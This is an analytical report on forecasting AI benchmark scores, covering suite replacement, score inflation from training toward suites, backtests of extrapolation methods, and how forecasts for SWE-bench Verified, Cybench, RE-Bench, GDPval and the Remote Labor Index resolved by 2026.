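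Artificial Analysis publishes an index of this kind. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists nine suites in the index and 14 "legacy" ones, including the MMLU-Pro knowledge test and a set of AIME problems. Some replacements are harder versions of the same suite. For example, HLE-Diamond has replaced Humanity's Last Exam, and a hard subset of CritPt v2 has replaced CritPt. Scores can soon be high again even after the suites change. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports a top score of 65 for Claude Fable 5.2.

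Changing the suites can also change the ranking. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, entered the index in fourth place in October 2026. It lost that place about a week later, when Artificial Analysis updated the index (Pearl, 2026, *The Biggest Benchmark in AI Just Updated*).

To continue a trend across such a change, a forecaster needs some systems' scores on both the old and new sets of suites. In the example, the same system averages 70% on the old set and 32.5% on the new one, so the 37.5-point fall comes entirely from the replacement. One system isn't enough to show how the two averages compare at other levels of capability. Epoch AI's capability index avoids most of the problem because it adjusts for each suite's difficulty.

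### Training towards a suite

Replacing suites makes progress look smaller than it is. Training towards a suite does the opposite, because it raises the score more than it raises the ability to do similar work. Suppose a system can complete 60% of the tasks it has never seen and has memorized the answers to a fifth of the suite. Its score is

0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 60% = 68%.

Suppose a model scores 60% on a benchmark. If its successor has memorized half the tasks and is no better at the rest, it will score 80%, which looks the same on a chart as real progress.

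Developers can get this effect without the answers by training a model on thousands of tasks in the same format, which may help it much more on the suite than on ordinary work. Keeping the test questions secret doesn't prevent this, and Akhtar and colleagues found no significant difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks. However, their sample included only four private benchmarks, so they could have missed a sizable difference.

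Akhtar and colleagues found high saturation in 43% of benchmarks less than two years old and 55% of those more than five years old, though the trend was not statistically significant. They suspect the cause is years of optimizing against the same tests. General progress would produce the same pattern, since systems are now much stronger than those the builders of old benchmarks had in mind. Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age, perhaps because their tasks are harder to imitate or simply harder.

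The most direct check is to write new tasks by the same procedure and run the same systems on them, as researchers did for ImageNet. In the example above, both systems would score about 60% on the new tasks, and the apparent improvement would disappear. A similar check on FrontierMath would not require new problems. OpenAI paid for the suite's development and has exclusive access to part of it, so one could compare OpenAI's models' scores on the problems the company has seen with their scores on the rest. If the two parts are equally hard, a gap that appears for OpenAI's models but not for its competitors' would suggest that access had helped.

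## How earlier extrapolations turned out

Several of the shorter published forecasts of benchmark scores have reached their target dates and can be compared with actual results. The projections that Mertens and colleagues made for text tasks run to 2030, so they can't be checked yet. Researchers have also run backtests, in which they hide the most recent scores, fit a curve to the older ones and see how well it predicts the hidden scores. A backtest is weaker evidence than a real forecast, because researchers can try many curves and recommend the one that happened to do best.

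### Forecasting from training compute

Early work predicted scores from training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. David Owen's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023) covered 11 model designs in 36 sizes and compute spanning five orders of magnitude.

Owen used scaling laws to estimate each model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from its size and the amount of its training data. He then calculated how much compute a model with the ideal balance of size and data would need to reach the same loss, which put models with different balances on one scale. Finally, he fitted an S-curve relating this compute to benchmark scores.

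He tested the method by hiding the strongest models' scores on two collections of questions, MMLU and BIG-Bench. For a tenfold increase in compute, the average error was 6 percentage points, and it grew with larger increases. Single BIG-Bench tasks were harder to predict. The error was under 10% for more than half of them, but some predictions were far off because scores jumped suddenly at a certain scale. Averages over many tasks are easier to predict because jumps that come earlier than expected partly cancel those that come later.

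The method also needed some models to have already made progress on the benchmark. When all the available models scored poorly, the fit did little to predict a steep rise.

A backtest like this uses the known compute of the hidden models, but anyone predicting next year's best score has to guess how much compute the best model will use. AI companies have mostly stopped publishing compute figures.

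### From dates to capability to scores

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, February 2025) proposed a method that needs only models' release dates and a measure of their capability. For that measure, the published forecasts used Elo ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people pick the better of two models' answers.

The first step is a straight line from release date to capability, fitted only to models that were the best available when they came out:

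capability = m × date + n.

The second step is an S-curve from capability to the score on a particular suite, fitted to all models, weak and strong:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = g × capability + h.

Suppose the best model has a rating of 1,300, the best rating rises by 100 points a year, and a suite has its midpoint at 1,350 with a slope of 0.015 per point. Today's best model should score 32% on the suite, and next year's, with a rating of 1,400, should score 68%.

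Substituting the first equation into the second gives log-odds that rise linearly with time, at a rate of g × m. Fitting scores directly to dates would give the same kind of curve, but the two-step method uses more data. It uses every leading model with a rating, rather than only the few that have attempted the suite, to estimate how fast capability rises, and it includes weaker models when estimating the suite's steepness.

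Pimpale and colleagues compared six versions in a backtest on 38 models and six question-answering suites. They sorted the models by release date into four equal groups, then predicted each later group by fitting each version to all the groups before it. Besides Elo, they tried a capability number derived from the models' scores on other benchmarks. The table shows the root-mean-square error for leading models, which gives extra weight to large misses.

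| How the score is predicted | From release date | From training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Directly | 12.5 points | 11.9 points |
| Through Elo | 9.5 points | 19.7 points |
| Through the benchmark-based number | 8.2 points | 10.5 points |

The method that predicts Elo from release date and then benchmark score from Elo came second in the backtest. Pimpale and colleagues used it anyway because almost every leading model has an Elo rating, while many lack the benchmark scores that the top method requires. The gap between the two methods is also small for a test with so few leading models. More seriously, some test periods lasted only two months, so the backtest is weak evidence of how accurate forecasts a year ahead would be.

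### How the forecasts for 2026 resolved

The forecasts covered SWE-bench Verified, Cybench and RE-Bench, three benchmarks on which models act as agents, using tools over many steps. RE-Bench consists of seven open-ended machine-learning problems, scored so that 0 matches the starting code and 1 matches human experts.

Pimpale and colleagues made separate forecasts for a simple harness and for the best public ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet already solved 62.2% of SWE-bench Verified with the best public harness for that model, compared with about 33% with their simple harness, which gave it a command line, Python and a file editor. For RE-Bench, they had only results from harnesses that nobody had tried hard to improve.

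Epoch AI later listed the best scores at the end of 2025, in a review of a separate forecasting survey.

| Suite | Forecast for January 2026, simple harness | Forecast, best public harness | Best score, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | none | 1.13 |

The outcomes are the best scores anyone reported, so they should be compared with the forecasts for the best harnesses. The top SWE-bench Verified score was 6 points below its forecast, and the top Cybench score was 16 points above. The root-mean-square error of these two forecasts is about 12 points, somewhat worse than the 9.5 in the backtest, which is unsurprising for forecasts made eleven months ahead.

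The choice of harness mattered more than either miss. The two forecasts for SWE-bench Verified are 33 points apart, and their dates for a 90% score are March 2026 and January 2028. A forecaster who was right about the pace of progress but assumed the wrong harness could still have missed the date by nearly two years.

Cybench scores may have exceeded the forecast for the same reason. Pimpale and colleagues noted that few people had worked on harnesses for Cybench, so past scores understated what the models could do. The trend fitted to those scores would then have been too low, and the later rise would include a one-time gain from people starting to work on harnesses. They also warned that the forecast might be too cautious because almost all the models used in the fit predated the spread of reasoning models. Both explanations could also apply to RE-Bench, where the forecast was far too low.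 The RE-Bench result is a little uncertain, because the score of 1.13 comes from a run of Gemini 3 Pro on only five of the seven problems.

The forecast intervals were too wide to rule out much. Pimpale and colleagues expected RE-Bench scores to reach the expert level of 1 around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. Scores reached that level about a year before the central date but within the interval.

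### The 2025 survey

The survey that Epoch AI reviewed asked people to forecast results on the same three suites and two others, OSWorld (simple computer tasks) and FrontierMath. AI Digest, a publication about AI, recruited most of the 421 respondents through its newsletter and social media. Half of all respondents expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030, so the sample was not representative of wider opinion.

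The median forecast for RE-Bench was 1.1, which was almost exactly right. The table shows the four suites scored in percentages, with each one's best score around the start of 2025, after OpenAI had announced o3.

| Suite | Score at the start | Median forecast | Outcome | Expected gain in log-odds | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 1.06 | 0.51 |
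| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.11 | 2.14 |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.53 | 2.10 |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 0.75 | 0.78 |

On average, the respondents expected a gain of 1.1 in log-odds and the suites gained 1.4, so they forecast the general pace well. They were worse at predicting which suites would improve fastest. They expected almost the same gain on Cybench and SWE-bench Verified, but Cybench gained four times as much.

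The median respondent was much more accurate than a prediction of no change over the year on Cybench and OSWorld, but only slightly more accurate on SWE-bench Verified. On Cybench, the median respondent missed by 20 points, and predicting no change would have missed by 47. The corresponding errors were 13 and 48 points on OSWorld, and 7 and 9 points on SWE-bench Verified.

Some respondents argued that scores on SWE-bench Verified would rise sharply because developers were competing on it and scores were on the steep part of their S-curve. Epoch AI found these arguments sensible and was puzzled that the score stopped at 81%. It doubted that faulty problems were responsible, since estimates it had seen put the error rate at 5–10%. OpenAI's February 2026 audit found serious faults in at least 16% of the suite, which makes faulty problems a more plausible explanation.

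In Epoch AI's own runs, the models had together solved 87% of the suite, counting every problem that any model had ever solved. A forecast of 87% or 88% could therefore come true only if one model solved about as many problems as all of those models had together. Pimpale and colleagues had assumed a ceiling of 100% for this suite, and the survey respondents seem to have assumed one of about 90%.

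Survey respondents who explained their Cybench forecasts often reasoned from how hard the tasks looked and did not use the trend. Some expected AI companies not to publicize high scores on a hacking test. The formal method and the survey both overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified and underestimated them on Cybench, so their agreement would have misled a forecaster who took it as confirmation.

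The respondents forecast benchmark scores well but were further off on revenue and public opinion, which the survey also covered. They expected the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion by the end of 2025, and it reached $30.4 billion. The survey's starting figure was out of date, but Epoch AI calculates that even the correct figure, combined with the fastest growth most respondents had in mind, would have given only about $19 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name computers and technology as the country's most important problem, about three times the actual share.

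### A line through three GDPval scores

Soon after OpenAI published GDPval in 2025, one forecaster fitted a straight line in log-odds to the scores of three models, each the best on the suite at its release. The line implied that experts would prefer AI work to a professional's 75% of the time by mid-2026 and 95% by late 2027.

Three points are barely enough to test whether a line is straight, and the forecaster called the extrapolation highly uncertain despite its good fit.

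Brand and Burnham put the top score at 74% in February 2026, but only 60 points of that are wins, and the rest are ties. With ties included, the score appears to meet the mid-2026 forecast several months early. The top-scoring model was GPT-5.2 Pro, from a generation OpenAI released in December 2025.

The two forecasts imply a gain of about 1.3 a year in log-odds. On that trend, a score of 75% in mid-2026 corresponds to roughly 60% in December 2025, which matches GPT-5.2 Pro's score if only wins count. If each tie counts as half a win, its score was 67%, about three months ahead of the trend. If ties count as full wins, it was about half a year ahead. The word "prefer" suggests counting only wins, but if the three original scores included ties, the comparison should too.

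The forecast for late 2027 may be impossible to resolve. OpenAI gave no GDPval figure for GPT-6 Astra and now cites an internal GDPval v2. Scores on the new version don't belong on the old version's trend line. Even on the old version, a 95% win rate may be unattainable because graders disagree.

The forecaster also concluded that AI could automate most of current US GDP as early as 2027. The line's early success does not support that conclusion, because the line covers only GDPval's self-contained assignments.

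### The Remote Labor Index from 2.5% to 41%

The choice of curve soon made a large difference to forecasts for the Remote Labor Index, whose scores started near the bottom of the scale. GDPval scores started in the middle, where different curves give similar short-term forecasts.

The best agent scored 2.5% at the index's launch in late October 2025. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety reported 15.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Anthropic announced the model's latest successor on November 9 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). According to *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), an article on the Dutch news site Welingelichte Kringen, the index's November 10 ranking listed Fable 5.2 at 41.3%, which would be 99 of the 240 projects.

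A forecaster in July could have drawn three simple curves through the first two scores.

| Curve through 2.5% and 15.8% | Forecast for November 2026 | Forecast for March 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line in percentages | 22% | 29% |
| Straight line in log-odds | 34% | 58% |
| Exponential | 40% | 100% |
| Reported score | 41.3% | |

The exponential curve came closest, but it's also the only one that must soon fail. The Center for AI Safety describes the score as doubling every three months, which fits the series well so far. Welingelichte Kringen points out that the doubling has to stop because a percentage can't exceed 100. Two more doublings from 41.3% would give 165%.

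When the score p is near zero, the exponential and the straight line in log-odds are almost the same curve. Because 1 − p is close to 1, the log-odds are close to the logarithm of p, and doubling the score adds about 0.7 to both. The curves separate only as the score approaches the middle of the scale. The November result is the first that could have distinguished them, but the comparison is too noisy. The launch score of 2.5% represents six projects and has a standard error of one percentage point, so luck on a couple of projects in 2025 is enough to make either curve look right. If the true rate at launch was 1.5%, the log-odds forecast for November rises to 40%, and if it was 3.5%, the exponential forecast falls to 34%.

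The result also depends heavily on one model, Fable 5.2, which was a day old at the time of the November ranking. Without it, the top score would have been Claude Opus 5.5's 21.3%, and the straight line in percentages would have been the best forecast. The next three models were GPT-6 Astra at 20.8%, Claude Fable 5.1 at 17.9% and Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 17.1%.

Starting the extrapolation earlier would have changed the curves' accuracy more than their ranking. In February 2026, the top score was about 4%. An exponential curve through 2.5% and 4% would have predicted roughly 13% for November, less than a third of the reported score. The scores appear to double steadily only if the dates are chosen after the fact.

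### Changes in harness and budget

Part of the rise on the Remote Labor Index comes from how the testers ran the models. Scale AI, which runs the human evaluations, says that at launch, agents worked either from a command line, through a harness called OpenHands, or by operating a computer with mouse and keyboard. The testers reported the better result, and each project had a $30 limit.

For the July runs, the Center for AI Safety switched to the companies' own coding agents, Claude Code and Codex CLI, and let the models operate a Linux desktop. The desktop had more than 30 professional programs, including Blender for 3D models and Audacity for sound, and a powerful graphics processor when a project needed one. The spending limit rose to $50 per project, and to $150 for Fable 5 because its tokens cost more. The Center also introduced the longer time limit and the second agent that criticizes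 drafts at this stage.

The record holder in July had five times the budget of the agents at launch. The Center said the critic improved results and helped turn extra spending into better work, but it has not yet published a careful study of how scores change with cost.

Running one of the 2025 agents in the new set-up would show how much of the rise came from the models. Suppose such an agent had scored 5% instead of 2.5%. The models would then account only for the rise from 5% to 15.8%. The exponential forecast for November would drop from 40% to 28%, and the log-odds forecast from 34% to 26%. Fable 5.2's score would look like a sharp acceleration instead of a continuing trend.

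Anthropic charges less for Fable 5.2 than for Fable 5.1, so a fixed budget buys more work from the newer model. That is real progress for a client who pays by the project, but a forecaster who wants to know how fast the models themselves are improving has to separate the effect of the lower price from improvements in the model.

The remaining projects may also be harder than those already solved. Welingelichte Kringen reports that AI does best at sound effects, logos, reports and data collection, and worst at projects with many files that must fit together, such as a 3D model of a house that has to look right from every side. If most of the unsolved 59% are projects like these, the score could flatten well before 100% even while capability keeps rising.

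### Whether the pace stayed steady

All these forecasts assume that progress on some scale continues at its past rate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research, gives reason to doubt that assumption for at least one company. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes the main estimate. Since October 2025, the capability of Anthropic's models, measured on the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, has been growing at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

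Suppose a suite's best score is 27% and the old pace would raise it by one unit of log-odds in a year, to 50%. At 1.9 times that pace it would reach 71%, or anywhere from 62% to 86% across METR's interval. A forecaster who accepts the acceleration therefore has a 24-point range for next year's score, before counting other sources of error.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change, and attributes most of it to Anthropic's use of AI in research. If that is right, the pace could rise again as the models improve. The causes are harder for outsiders to judge, because METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR also says much of this evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. According to The Indian Express, staff using Anthropic's best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as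 productive, but that figure comes from informal polls and interviews.

The estimate also depends partly on models the public can't test. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that adding recent unreleased models raised it from about 1.7 to 1.9. He says that with public models alone, one could argue that there was a single jump when Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos and that the rate otherwise stayed the same. He rejects that reading and thinks the unreleased models rule it out.

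A forecast depends on whether a recent gain was a single jump or a lasting change in the rate. Suppose capability used to rise 10 index points a year and rose 19 last year. Next year's gain should be 10 points if 9 of last year's were a single jump, but 19 if the rate itself has changed. If the first assumption predicts a score of 50% on a suite with a slope of 0.1, the second predicts 71%.

Across all companies, the best public scores showed little acceleration over the same period. The top score for a released model on Epoch AI's index rose from 150 with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 166 with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 15 points a year. Epoch AI reports a rate of 14 points a year since September 2024. Anthropic's models could improve faster than this if they were catching up with the leader, or if the fastest gains were in models Anthropic had not yet released. The old pace was still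 a good guide to the best public score until September 2026.

METR's finding can't explain the misses on Cybench and RE-Bench, because those forecasts mostly cover months before October 2025. The Remote Labor Index series falls entirely within the faster period, and Anthropic holds its two most recent records. The score on the index rose by about 0.25 a month in log-odds from the launch to July and by 0.33 a month from July to November. That might be a further acceleration, but uncertainty in the launch score alone could account for the difference.
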